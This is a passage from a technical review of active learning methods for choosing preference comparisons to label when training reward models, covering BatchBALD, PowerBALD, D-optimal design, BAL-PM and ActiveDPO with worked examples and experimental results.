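### Why large batches require sampling

Calculating the joint entropy of a batch of k comparisons requires the probability of each of the 2^k combinations of answers, or about a billion combinations for a batch of 30. The probability of a combination is the product of its k label probabilities under each plausible model, averaged over the models.

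Greedy selection saves some of this work. The batch so far stays the same while the candidates vary, so the computer can store the probabilities of its outcomes and multiply them by the probabilities of each candidate's two possible labels. But each added query still doubles the number of outcomes. Kirsch and colleagues therefore used 10,000 randomly sampled outcomes whenever that was faster than listing them all. With ten possible digits per image, they switched to sampling after roughly four images. Preference labels have only two values, so the same limit of 10,000 outcomes would allow exact calculation for up to 13 comparisons.

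The calculation has to use the same plausible models for every query, or it will miss the dependencies between labels. Kirsch and colleagues generate their models with dropout, which switches off random parts of one network, so they keep each random pattern fixed while scoring the pool. An ensemble's members are separate networks, so they already stay the same from query to query.

A small ensemble causes a different problem. In this calculation, the labels can reveal at most which member is right, so the estimate for M equally likely members can't exceed log₂ M bits, which is 2 bits for four members and about 3.3 for ten. Once a batch gets close to this limit, every remaining query seems to add almost nothing, even though real answers would still be informative, and the choice between queries becomes nearly arbitrary. A batch of several hundred comparisons would need many more plausible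 models than the few networks common in reward-model ensembles.

BatchBALD worked well on small batches of images. In the test with extra copies of every digit, where BALD did worse than random selection, BatchBALD kept learning efficiently with batches of ten. On the original MNIST images, it needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy and 200 to reach 95%, while BALD needed 120 and 250. BatchBALD learned almost as fast as choosing one image at a time.

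The computing time is a bigger problem. In *Stochastic Batch Acquisition*, Kirsch and colleagues report that BatchBALD is rarely practical for more than five to ten examples at a time. Choosing 500 images from a pool of 10,000 took more than eight hours, compared with seven minutes for BADGE. Having two possible labels instead of ten would reduce the time but not make it negligible. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) proposes Large BatchBALD, an approximation that aims for comparable quality with less computation, especially for large batches.

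### Adding noise to single scores

*Stochastic Batch Acquisition* offers a much faster substitute, which took 0.2 seconds for the same 500 images. It scores each query separately, adds random noise to the scores, and selects the k queries with the highest noisy scores.

Top-k selection assumes that the ranking stays the same as labels come in. Kirsch and colleagues tested this with a network trained on 20 images of digits. As the network learned from more images, the correlation between its first ranking and later ones fell, and the ranking changed most among the images that had scored highest. They therefore treat the current ranking as an uncertain forecast of later ones.

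PowerBALD adds noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each query's BALD score. Taking the top k is then the same as drawing k queries one at a time without replacement, with each query's probability proportional to its BALD score raised to a power β. A very large β gives top-k selection, and β = 0 gives uniform random selection. A query with a score of zero is never chosen.

The two close relatives of PowerBALD add noise in different places. The softmax version adds it to the score, which makes a query's selection probability proportional to e^(β × score). The soft-rank version adds it to the logarithm of the query's rank, so only the order of the scores matters, which helps when the order is reliable but the scores are not. Kirsch and colleagues consider the power version the most sensible for BALD. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) had already combined stochastic selection with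 an evaluation-oriented score.

None of these methods compares queries with each other, so they can reduce duplication only by chance. For example, a pool might contain 50 copies of query 1, each scoring 0.531 bits, and 50 queries on unrelated subjects, each scoring 0.390 bits. For a batch of ten, top-k selection would pick ten copies. PowerBALD would pick about six on average with β = 1 and about nine with β = 8, while uniform random selection would average five. If copies made up 90% of the pool, they would also make up about 90% of a random batch, and PowerBALD would pick at least as many on average.

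Even so, PowerBALD and the soft-rank version almost matched BatchBALD on a set of digits with four copies of each image, and with a tuned β, stochastic selection did better. The stochastic methods also outperformed BADGE. However, the batch sizes differed, with BatchBALD choosing five images at a time, the stochastic methods ten, and BADGE 20. With batches of 100 on a more realistic image dataset, PowerBALD performed as well as BADGE and better than BALD.

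### From the Bradley-Terry model to D-optimal design

The other way to avoid counting 2^k outcomes is to replace the exact calculation with a formula. Such a formula exists when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because one part of the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on which response wins.

BADGE has to choose between two gradients, −(1 − p)ψ and pψ. The derivative of p with respect to the reward weights is p(1 − p)ψ, so differentiating either gradient gives the same matrix, p(1 − p)ψψᵀ. This matrix is the curvature of the loss, which measures how much the comparison's label will narrow down the weights. Because it is the same for both answers, we don't need to average over them.

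Adding the curvatures of all the comparisons in a batch gives its Fisher information matrix:

M = Σ p(1 − p)ψψᵀ

Shen and colleagues interpret the two factors separately. The matrix ψψᵀ is large when the two responses have very different features, and p(1 − p) is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. They point out that a match between a chess champion and a beginner gives little information about either player's ability, because the result is so predictable.

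The step from M to bits requires an approximation. With enough labels, the distribution of plausible weights comes close to a Gaussian, or bell curve, in d dimensions. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on the determinant of its covariance matrix, whose inverse is called the precision matrix. If the weights start out independent with a variance of 1, the precision matrix is the identity matrix I, and labeling the batch changes it to roughly I + M. The drop in entropy is the information gained:

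Information ≈ ½ log₂ det(I + M) bits

D-optimal design maximizes this determinant. Statisticians have used the method for decades to plan experiments, and according to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* it is particularly popular in recent work on collecting preferences. The past-aware version adds the information from earlier labels to M, so comparisons that repeat that information score lower.

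Other designs use different summaries of the same matrix. A-optimal design minimizes the sum of the weights' variances, and G-optimal design minimizes the uncertainty of predictions. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimal design because computing its score doesn't require inverting the matrix or choosing in advance which predictions matter.

The approximation is poor for strong contrasts early in a project. If ψ = (4, 0) and p is 50%, the formula gives 1.16 bits for one label, but a choice between two options can't provide more than one bit. The formula tends to overvalue comparisons between very different responses at this stage, but the error shrinks as labels narrow the range of plausible weights.

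### The link to determinantal point processes

The batch can be written as a matrix Ψ with one row per comparison, where each row is ψ multiplied by the square root of p(1 − p). The Fisher information M is then ΨᵀΨ, a table with d rows and d columns. Reversing the order gives ΨΨᵀ, a table with k rows and k columns, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of comparisons. This is the kernel block of a DPP with a linear kernel, where a comparison's score is the length of its row. A standard identity connects the two tables:

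det(I + ΨΨᵀ) = det(I + ΨᵀΨ)

The left side measures how much the comparisons overlap, and the right side measures how well the batch determines the weights. Because they are equal, penalizing overlap with this kernel is the same as seeking information. The only difference from the DPP is the added I, which comes from the prior uncertainty about the weights.

Three queries from the successive elimination example show what it changes. V has ψ = (2.0, 0.0), W has ψ = (2.1, 0.1) and Y has ψ = (0.2, 1.9). The first feature is length, the second is friendliness, and the reward model is new, so every prediction is 50%:

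| Batch | DPP determinant, det(ΨΨᵀ) | With the prior, det(I + ΨΨᵀ) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and Y | 0.985 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| V and W | 0.0025 | 3.11 | 0.82 |
| V and an exact copy | 0 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| V, W and Y | 0 | 5.91 | 1.28 |

Both determinants are larger for W and Y than for the near-copies V and W, but by very different margins. The DPP makes W and Y nearly 400 times as likely to be selected as V and W, although they provide only 22% more information. With the prior, V provides 0.50 bits and an exact copy adds another 0.29, whereas the DPP would give the copy no value.

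In the batch of three, the prior removes the rank limit of a linear kernel, whose determinant is zero whenever a batch has more comparisons than features. D-optimal design without a prior has the opposite limit, because det(ΨᵀΨ) is zero whenever a batch has fewer comparisons than features. Adding the identity matrix I keeps both determinants at 1 or above, so batches of any size can be ranked. Shen and colleagues mention adding the prior to avoid a determinant of zero.

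The identity also saves computation, since a computer can use whichever table is smaller. For a batch of 500 comparisons with 64 features, the smaller table has 64 rows.

Like BatchBALD's score, the information formula has diminishing returns, and adding a query never lowers its value. Greedy selection therefore has the same 63% guarantee, and it doesn't require sampling outcomes. Each step adds the query with the largest p(1 − p)ψᵀ(I + M)⁻¹ψ, where M is computed from the queries already in the batch.

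### Eight selection rules compared

Shen and colleagues' paper, since published as *Active Reward Modeling*, contains the broadest test of these methods on language-model comparisons. It compares eight rules:

| Rule | What it favors |
|---|---|
| D-optimal | A large determinant of the batch's Fisher information |
| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, with earlier labels included |
| Design matrix | A large determinant of Σψψᵀ, without the factor p(1 − p) |
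| Entropy | Predictions close to 50% |
| Maximum difference | A large gap in predicted reward |
| Coreset | A small set that approximates the training loss |
| BatchBALD | Mutual information between the batch's labels and the parameters |
| Random | Nothing |

The three language models were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B. The prompts came from Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, and a stand-in reward model supplied the labels. Each of the 40,000 training prompts had ten responses, which form 45 pairs to compare. Each round used 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible comparisons, and 20,000 of these became candidates. The reward model being trained had three hidden layers of 64 units, so its last-layer ψ had 64 features.

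Both D-optimal rules beat all the others on both datasets and with responses from all three models. Doubling the number of hidden units or drawing 1,000 prompts per round made little difference, and the advantage held for batches from 125 to 1,000 comparisons.

D-optimal design combines p and ψ, and it beat both entropy, which uses only p, and the design-matrix rule, which uses only ψ. Its score differs from the design-matrix rule's only in the factor p(1 − p), so its advantage over that rule suggests that the factor helps. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which uses D-optimal design to choose both the conversations and the people who judge them, makes the theoretical case for this factor. It criticizes designs based on an unweighted sum because they aren't guaranteed to be optimal when labels follow a preference model. The factor matters little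 at the start, when most predictions are near 50%. Later, a comparison with a 97% prediction provides only about a ninth as much Fisher information as an even one with the same ψ.

BatchBALD's weaker results are harder to interpret, since in theory it measures the same quantity more directly. Shen and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it has to make assumptions about the uncertainty in every layer of the network, while their method treats only the last layer as uncertain. Batch size could be another cause. Their smallest batch was more than ten times the size at which BatchBALD is usually practical, and with a limited set of plausible models, most of the later picks would be nearly arbitrary. The test therefore shows that BatchBALD was a poor choice under these conditions, but mutual information could still be the right goal.

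In an experiment with points on a plane, selecting comparisons by entropy mostly paired points with similar rewards, while the maximum-difference rule paired extreme points with many others. BatchBALD's choices were varied but had no clear pattern.

### Comparisons across prompts

Shen and colleagues also let the rules pair responses to different prompts. An annotator might then have to compare a soup recipe with a refusal to forge a doctor's note and judge which is the better answer to its own prompt. The 5,000 responses in each round form about 12.5 million possible pairs, from which the researchers again sampled 20,000 candidates.

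The D-optimal rules still did best. In most cases, comparing responses across prompts helped every rule learn from fewer labels. The entropy rule improved the most, possibly because the candidates overlapped less. When every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the 20,000 candidates include about 40 of the 45 possible comparisons for each prompt, and the entropy rule has no way to avoid choosing several that share responses.

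The stand-in reward model makes these results hard to apply to people. It scores every response on a single scale, so it can compare any two consistently. Human annotators may not have such a scale. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't establish one, because adding 10 to the reward of every response to that prompt doesn't change the predicted outcome of any such comparison. So a reward model trained only on these comparisons hasn't learned from people how responses to different prompts compare. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing across prompts assumes a shared reward scale, and that rewards might change too abruptly between prompts for one to help with another.

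### A shortcut that misses duplicates

Shen and colleagues describe a rule for choosing D-optimal batches that doesn't check a batch for duplicates. To avoid searching for the batch with the largest determinant, they start with the whole pool in the batch, giving every candidate a weight of 1. For each candidate, they calculate how fast the determinant would fall if that candidate's weight decreased, then take the k candidates with the largest effect.

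Working out that gradient gives a simple score. If M is the Fisher information of the entire pool, a candidate's score is proportional to

p(1 − p)ψᵀM⁻¹ψ

This expression doesn't depend on the other candidates in the batch, so exact duplicates receive equal scores. The score is better than entropy, but selecting the k highest-scoring candidates (top-k selection) still ignores repetition within the batch.

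The score measures how unusual a comparison is in the pool. If the pool has many comparisons along one direction, M is large in that direction and each of them scores low. A comparison along a rare direction scores high, and so do any copies of it.

Scoring each question separately can fill a batch with copies of one question. For example, a pool might have 100 copies of a question about length, with ψ = (2, 0), and four copies of a question about friendliness, with ψ = (0, 2). All predictions are 50%. Each copy of the length question scores 1/100 and each copy of the friendliness question scores 1/4, so a batch of four contains only the friendliness question. Without a prior, the determinant of this batch's information matrix is zero, the lowest possible value. With a prior, the batch provides 1.16 bits, while two copies of each question would provide 1.58. Greedy selection finds the better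 batch because a question's score falls once a copy of it is in the batch.

The past-aware rule doesn't solve this, because two new copies still get equal scores.

Exact copies are uncommon in real pools, but comparisons often share a response. If a prompt has ten responses and one is unusual, its nine comparisons with the others may all have rare difference vectors. In the experiment with points on a plane, D-optimal selection often compared many points with a single one, which Shen and colleagues call an anchoring point. Anchoring points may be useful, but a score that ignores the rest of the batch could produce the same pattern.

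The experiments therefore support D-optimal scores more than diversity within a batch. If the researchers used the ranking they describe, it succeeded by favoring uncertain comparisons that are rare in the pool. A version that also made each batch diverse might have done even better.

It would help to draw candidates at random in proportion to their scores, an option Shen and colleagues mention. In the small pool, the 100 questions about length have a total score of 1 and so do the four about friendliness, so the first draw is equally likely to come from either group. Selecting greedily and updating the matrix after each choice would be more reliable. Choosing 500 comparisons from 20,000 with 64 features this way takes about 40 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can finish in seconds, so the shortcut wasn't necessary at the scale of these experiments.

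### Batches in other D-optimal methods

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) present a method called Dope in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*. Dope finds the probability distribution over queries that maximizes the log-determinant of the average of ψψᵀ, then draws each query independently from it. A query can be a list of any length, and a comparison is a list of two items. Because the distribution doesn't depend on the answers, all the queries can go to annotators in one batch, but the method leaves out p(1 − p). Near-copies of a query share its probability, so in the small pool, length and friendliness would each get half, however many copies there were. The independent draws can still repeat a query, and a batch of four would have a one in eight chance of covering only length or only friendliness. The researchers prove that their design also minimizes the worst prediction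 error across the pool, and that uniform sampling can do much worse when only one query tests a particular feature.

*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO infers a response's reward from how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. The paper's algorithm, ADPO, includes the factor p(1 − p) and a prior. Formally it has no batches, because it picks one comparison, gets its label, and updates the design matrix before picking the next. In the experiments, however, each comparison was chosen from 256 random candidates, and the model was refit only when the number of labels reached a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Between refits, each choice depends on the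 earlier choices but not on their labels. Annotators could therefore label all the comparisons chosen between two refits in parallel, and the updated matrix would still discourage near-copies. A second version, ADPO+, uses existing labels to choose which comparisons to train on.

A batch can also end when it contains enough information. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gathers unlabeled pairs of trajectories until the determinant of their design matrix has grown by a set proportion. It then uses greedy D-optimal selection to choose a batch of those pairs that people can label in parallel. Near-identical behavior increases the determinant slowly, which postpones the next batch.

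*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explicitly builds diversity into each batch. In every round, the method generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 comparisons, and selects 50. It represents each comparison by φ, the difference between the gradients of its two responses' rewards with respect to the language model's parameters. It repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest φᵀV⁻¹φ, where V is the sum of φφᵀ over the comparisons chosen so far, and updates V after each pick. Updating V doesn't require labels, so all 50 comparisons can go to annotators together.

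Shen and colleagues' ranking lacks this update. Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ, so the rule is greedy D-optimal selection. When a comparison with score s joins the batch, the score of an exact copy falls to s/(1 + s), while an unrelated comparison keeps its score. For example, a copy's score would drop from 1 to 0.5, or from 9 to 0.9.

However, ActiveDPO leaves out p(1 − p), so it can choose an unusual comparison whose answer is obvious. It also needs more computation than methods based on last-layer features, because it runs every candidate response forward and backward through the language model. To reduce this computation, Lin and colleagues calculate gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress them to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. They also rescale the gradients to the same length, which corrects a bias toward short responses,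 since these tend to have larger gradients.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Reward models supplied the labels and scored the results. ActiveDPO generally got higher rewards than two other active methods, although with Llama-2-7B on the summaries, the methods' rewards had almost converged by the last round. The main ablations cover the rescaling and the size of the projection but not the update to V, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from diversity within each batch.

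## What happens when prompt coverage is added to the uncertainty score?

D-optimal design treats two comparisons as redundant when their difference vectors point the same way. A simpler test is whether their prompts are alike. Melo and colleagues built a method around that test after finding that close to a third of BALD's picks on the TL;DR data repeated a prompt. They call it BAL-PM, for Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling. It keeps BALD as the measure of uncertainty and adds a second term:

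score = BALD + β × entropy of the acquired prompts, counting the candidate's own

The acquired prompts are those from all earlier rounds plus those already in the current batch. Their entropy is high when they are spread widely through the embedding space rather than clustered around a few subjects. The weight β sets how much uncertainty the method will give up to select a prompt unlike those already acquired.

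### Estimating entropy from neighbors

The entropy of a two-way choice can be calculated directly from its probabilities. Prompts are points in a continuous space, with no list of outcomes to sum over, so their entropy has to be estimated from how crowded the space is around each point.

Draw a ball of radius R around a prompt and count the acquired prompts inside it, n. The density there is roughly n divided by the volume of the ball, and in d dimensions the volume grows as R^d. A prompt in a sparse region adds more to the entropy, so its contribution should rise with R and fall with n. Melo and colleagues use the KSG estimator, a method from 2004 that also behaves sensibly when n is zero. After dropping constants and dividing by d, the candidate's contribution is

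coverage = log R − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / d

The sum is 0 when n is 0, 1 when n is 1, and 1.5 when n is 2.

BAL-PM sets R to the distance between a prompt and its k-th nearest neighbor in the whole pool, labeled or not. These distances never change, so BAL-PM can compute them once, before the first round. The TL;DR data has about 14,000 distinct prompts, which gives roughly 98 million distances, far fewer than between all pairs of comparisons. Early on, the few hundred labeled prompts would be too sparse to estimate how tightly prompts are packed, but the whole pool is large enough.

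If the pool lists a prompt once for each of its comparisons, k must be larger than the number of copies; otherwise R is zero and its logarithm is undefined. If d is the true length of the embedding, say 4,096, the first acquired neighbor lowers the coverage by only 1/4,096, so repeats barely affect the score. For the number of acquired neighbors to matter, d has to be much smaller, which makes it a second tuning constant alongside β.

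### How one pick lowers its neighbors' scores

Suppose five candidates come from a larger pool of Reddit posts, and their prompts lie along a line. A, B and C are posts about relationships, D is about a job, and E is a garbled post unlike anything else. No acquired prompt is near any of them yet. With d = 1, β = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Candidate | Position | R | BALD | Score at first | After picking A |
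|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 0.53 | 0.622 | in the batch |
| B | 1 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 0.612 | 0.512 |
| C | 2 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.592 | 0.492 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.581 | 0.581 |
| E | 30 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.448 | 0.448 |

A has the highest score, so it is picked first. It lies within 2.5 of both B and C, so their counts rise from 0 to 1 and their scores each drop by 0.1. D's score stays the same, and D is picked second, whereas top-k selection would have picked B.

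The penalty lowers a candidate's score without excluding it, and B is still the third pick, at 0.512. A second acquired neighbor lowers the score by only another 0.05 and a third by about 0.03, so a subject on which the ensemble disagrees strongly can still appear several times. Because each added neighbor lowers the score by less, coverage has the most effect when a region has few acquired prompts. Once 20 acquired prompts surround a candidate, one more changes its score by less than 0.005, and the choice between candidates in such regions depends mostly on BALD.

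### The full algorithm

The whole procedure fits into the usual loop:

1. Run every prompt and response through a frozen language model once and store the features.
2. Compute R for every prompt.
3. Train an ensemble of adapters, small networks that turn the stored features into rewards, on the labels so far.
4. Use the ensemble to calculate BALD for every comparison in the pool.
5. Add the comparison with the highest combined score to the batch, raise the count of every prompt whose ball contains the new one, and recompute the coverage. Repeat until the batch is full.
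6. Send the batch to annotators, then return to step 3.

Within step 5, only the coverage term changes. BALD scores come from the ensemble's predictions, which stay the same until the adapters train on new labels. Coverage depends only on the prompts, so BAL-PM can update it after each pick, before any new labels arrive. This gives BAL-PM the effect of greedy joint selection without enumerating possible answers, which BatchBALD has to do. However, the coverage term is only a proxy for the overlap between labels. Two similar prompts get the same penalty whether they test the same preference or unrelated ones.

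The BALD score is frozen because it comes from an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, also covers a Bayesian linear head, a single layer that calculates its uncertainty from a running sum of ψψᵀ. If the sum leaves out the factor p(1 − p), as it does in *RewardUQ*, it can be updated without labels, so both terms could change after every pick.

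### Results on Reddit posts and news articles

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on the TL;DR comparisons, using the existing human labels. Each run had 75 rounds of 320 comparisons, or 24,000 labels, and they repeated the runs with five random seeds. They judged each preference model by its log-likelihood on held-out comparisons, which is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. A model that always gives that choice 50% scores −0.69, and one that always gives it 73% scores −0.31. Unlike accuracy, log-likelihood is lower for a confident error than for a narrow one.

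BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles from the CNN/DM dataset. If random selection took 24,000 labels, BAL-PM would take about 16,000 for Reddit and 7,700 for news. All the training labels came from Reddit, so the news result measures transfer to a different kind of text, where a model trained on a narrow set of subjects would have few relevant examples to draw on.

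After 24,000 labels, BAL-PM's preference model came close to one trained on all 92,858 comparisons. The dataset makes this easier because it has more than six comparisons per prompt, so a quarter of the labels is enough to cover every prompt at least once. Datasets with one comparison per prompt may need a larger share of their labels to get similar results.

Melo and colleagues say the savings could be hundreds of thousands of dollars and months of work at the current scale of language models. Cutting a third of 100,000 labels would save $200,000 only if each label cost about six dollars. Projects that hire medical or scientific experts could well pay that much, but many general-purpose projects would save less.

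These gains more likely come from removing the repetition that was holding BALD back than from covering more prompts than random selection does. With less repetition, BALD's preference for uncertain comparisons can improve the results. BAL-PM had little room to beat random selection on coverage, because a random batch of 320 already has almost no repeats, and 24,000 random picks would reach about 86% of the prompts if every prompt had the same number of comparisons. Using distances between prompts may also help by spreading the batch over subjects as well as posts. Testing BALD with a cap of one comparison per prompt, which is a much simpler method, would help to separate the effect of removing repetition from the effect of using distances.

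BAL-PM also beat PowerBALD and its softmax and soft-rank relatives, which reduce repetition only by chance.

The gains were similar when the frozen features came from language models with 70 billion and 140 billion parameters. Scaling up this way takes little extra compute because only the adapters need retraining. However, a bigger model does not guarantee better uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that the benefits tapered off with size, which it attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

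### What each term contributes

Setting β to zero leaves only the BALD term, and a very large β leaves only the coverage term. Melo and colleagues tried each term by itself, and neither did as well as the two combined. Selecting by coverage alone would use as many labels on posts where the ensemble's predictions already agree as on posts where they don't.

The five candidates show how β moves the batch from one extreme to the other:

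| β | First four picks, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.02 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.1 | A, D, B, E |
| 1 | E, D, A, B |

At β = 0.02, the penalty is too small to change anything, so the method behaves like top-k selection. At β = 1, the garbled post comes first even though it has the lowest BALD score of the five. The useful range also depends on the embedding, because the coverage term varies more when a model places prompts further apart in some regions than in others. A value of β that works with one base model may therefore need retuning for another, which requires labels.

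Replacing BALD with total uncertainty, which includes the randomness in the labels, made the results worse. Coverage can't correct for that randomness, since it would just spread the wasted labels over more posts.

### Where prompt coverage goes wrong

At β = 0.1, the fourth pick was E rather than C, although C's BALD score is two and a half times E's. By then C had two acquired neighbors, while E had none and its R was large. Real pools contain many prompts like E, such as accidental pastes, posts in a rare language, and text that a web scraper has mangled. The logarithm limits the effect of isolation, since doubling a prompt's distance from its neighbors adds only 0.07 to its score here. Still, developers using BAL-PM should clean the pool first or cap R.

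The coverage term also doesn't account for the responses. Picking one of the earlier vaccine comparisons would lower the other's score as if the two were duplicates, while picking one of the two refusal comparisons wouldn't lower the other's score. *Active Reward Modeling* avoids both errors to the extent that its features capture how the responses differ.

BAL-PM suits the TL;DR data better than it would suit most datasets. Every task is to summarize a post, so annotators probably apply similar standards throughout, and most of the variety comes from the posts. Each post also has many pairs, so BALD can select the same post repeatedly. In a pool with one comparison per prompt, BALD couldn't select a prompt twice, and the coverage term could only reduce repetition among near-identical prompts. An open-ended chat dataset would be a harder test, since comparing responses to a single request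 can involve judging length, tone, safety and accuracy.

The only limitation that Melo and colleagues list in their slides is that BAL-PM relies strongly on the quality of the language model's features. BAL-PM uses these features to compute the distances between prompts and as the input to the adapters.

### Later evidence on its parts

Independent replications of BAL-PM are hard to find, but later work has tested or reused pieces of it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* cites Melo and colleagues as a precedent for its uncertainty-aware reward model. It treats selection as a dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. The method therefore chooses which two responses to compare for a given prompt, not which prompts to send out, so it doesn't test the coverage term.

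*RewardUQ* is more directly relevant to the adapters. It tested several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model on RewardBench, a standard test of preference predictions, using a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. When the features came from a general-purpose model, ensembles of small networks on frozen features did worse than methods that adjust the language model itself. The ensembles did much better with features from a model that other developers had already trained to predict rewards. The paper concludes that most earlier studies, which started from generic models, could have chosen better.

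BAL-PM might therefore improve if only its base model were changed. This is a guess, because *RewardUQ* didn't use its uncertainty estimates to choose which comparisons to label. A reward-tuned model also starts with much of the knowledge that the labels are meant to provide, so choosing comparisons well could save fewer labels.

Melo and colleagues' experiments don't address whether a higher log-likelihood leads to a better language model, and it may not. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives the example of a prompt with three responses, where a reward model correctly identifies the best one but is uncertain which of the other two is better. That uncertainty lowers its log-likelihood on comparisons between those two, but doesn't affect a language model that learns to give the best response.

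*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did measure trained language models. It tested an active method on models with up to 7 billion parameters, using online DPO, which collects comparisons between responses the current model has just written. The judges were other models instead of people. The active method did not consistently improve the win rate, which is how often the judges preferred the trained model to its starting point. With one weak judge, the win rate often exceeded 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points, so a model can get worse even when its win rate is high.

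Choosing comparisons actively did help in one fragile case. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B to be harmless with a safety-focused judge, random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with results that varied greatly between seeds. The active method left its accuracy almost unchanged. Log-likelihood on held-out comparisons would not have shown this difference.

We can learn little about BAL-PM from these results. The active method first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest gaps in implied reward, whose labels should be the easiest to guess. It has no ensemble and no term for variety, and Oh and colleagues say diversity-based methods remain to be tried.

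*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which also trains the language model as choices come in, reports a much more favorable result. With fewer than 20,000 choices, its algorithm matched ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The paper also projects a thousandfold gain at a million choices, but this extrapolates well beyond the data. The algorithm combines a network that models uncertainty about rewards with a rule for choosing informative comparisons. It also adds a small positive nudge to each training signal, and the baseline learned from a fixed dataset, so the tenfold gain can't be credited to the choice of comparisons alone.

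## Do diverse batches beat random ones?

A method for choosing diverse batches is worth using only if it beats random selection, which needs no reward model, embeddings or tuning. Top-k selection is a weak baseline because much of a diverse batch's gain over it comes from removing repetition that the ranking caused, and a random batch has little repetition to remove.

The TL;DR data shows how varied a random batch can be. Suppose its 14,000 or so prompts are all equally common, so that any two comparisons share a prompt about once in 14,000 times. For a batch of 320:

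Pairs of comparisons in the batch = 320 × 319 / 2 = 51,040

Expected pairs that share a prompt = 51,040 / 14,000 ≈ 3.6

The true number is slightly lower, about 3.1, because a random batch never includes the same comparison twice. In BALD's batches of the same size, close to a hundred comparisons repeated a prompt.

Random batches are less varied in some pools. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the 20,000 candidates in each round came from 500 prompts. A random batch of 500 would cover about 64% of those prompts, so more than a third of its comparisons would repeat a prompt already in the batch. Random selection may therefore have been easier to beat there than on the TL;DR data. Taking one random comparison from each prompt would be a stronger baseline and would take no more effort.

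### Three active rules and no gain

Gleave and Irving compared active and random selection on the TL;DR data, using a reward model with 417 million parameters and a budget of 4,096 labels. They tested plain uncertainty, ensemble disagreement (the variance rule) and Thompson sampling, which picks a random ensemble member and chooses the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.

Over five training runs, no rule was significantly more accurate than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and when the researchers tested the models on news articles. The rules scored uncertainty and had no term for variety, so the experiment doesn't show whether diverse batches beat random ones.

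The experiment also left little room for improvement. A model of the same size that Gleave and Irving trained on the full dataset agreed with human labels only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Variation between runs could easily hide a modest benefit from choosing 4,096 labels well.

The researchers considered three explanations. The uncertainty estimates could be poor, the rules could be using good estimates badly, or all the comparisons could be about equally informative. In the last case, no rule could do much better than random selection.

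They favor the first explanation because estimated uncertainty correlated only weakly with error. The correlation rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to only 0.36 with 42, enough to explain about 13% of the variation in error. They doubt that the selection rule alone was the problem, because a similar rule had helped Christiano and colleagues on about three quarters of their robot and Atari tasks. They didn't rule out the last explanation. To test it, they suggest repeatedly choosing the comparisons that most improve accuracy on held-out data, which would estimate the best result any rule could achieve.

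Even a weak correlation between uncertainty and error should have helped somewhat. Suppose both follow bell curves, and a rule picks the most uncertain of 16 candidates. The error on its picks would average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean if the two were perfectly correlated, and 0.64 above with a correlation of 0.36. By this rough calculation, the variance rule did pick comparisons that the model predicted worse than average, but labeling them didn't produce a measurable gain. One noisy label may not be enough to correct such an error, or the correction may not carry over to other comparisons.

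### Poor estimates or redundant batches?

Melo and colleagues also blamed redundant batches when BALD failed to beat random selection. But repeated prompts can't explain much of Gleave and Irving's result, because they chose each comparison from 16 random candidates. Their 320 picks came from 5,120 candidates, an average of only 0.37 per post. Even if every candidate on a given post were picked, that post would usually appear at most once.

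Drawing candidates at random does less to prevent repetition across prompts. Suppose a tenth of the comparisons in the pool test whether annotators prefer longer summaries. A random draw of 16 candidates will include at least one of these 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). If the ensemble disagreed most about length, up to 81% of the picks could test it, compared with 10% under random selection. Gleave and Irving's batches may therefore have been redundant in a way that counting prompts wouldn't reveal.

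Poor estimates are still the better-supported explanation for their result. Redundancy has more support in Melo and colleagues' experiments, where adding prompt coverage was enough for BAL-PM to beat random selection. The two problems can also occur together. An experiment could measure how much each one matters by running the variance rule on 16 random candidates and on the whole pool, each with and without a cap on repeated prompts.

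### Active selection in online DPO

The most direct recent challenge to active selection comes from Oh and colleagues. They adapted a rule that Muldrew and colleagues published in 2024, which keeps the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gaps in implied reward.

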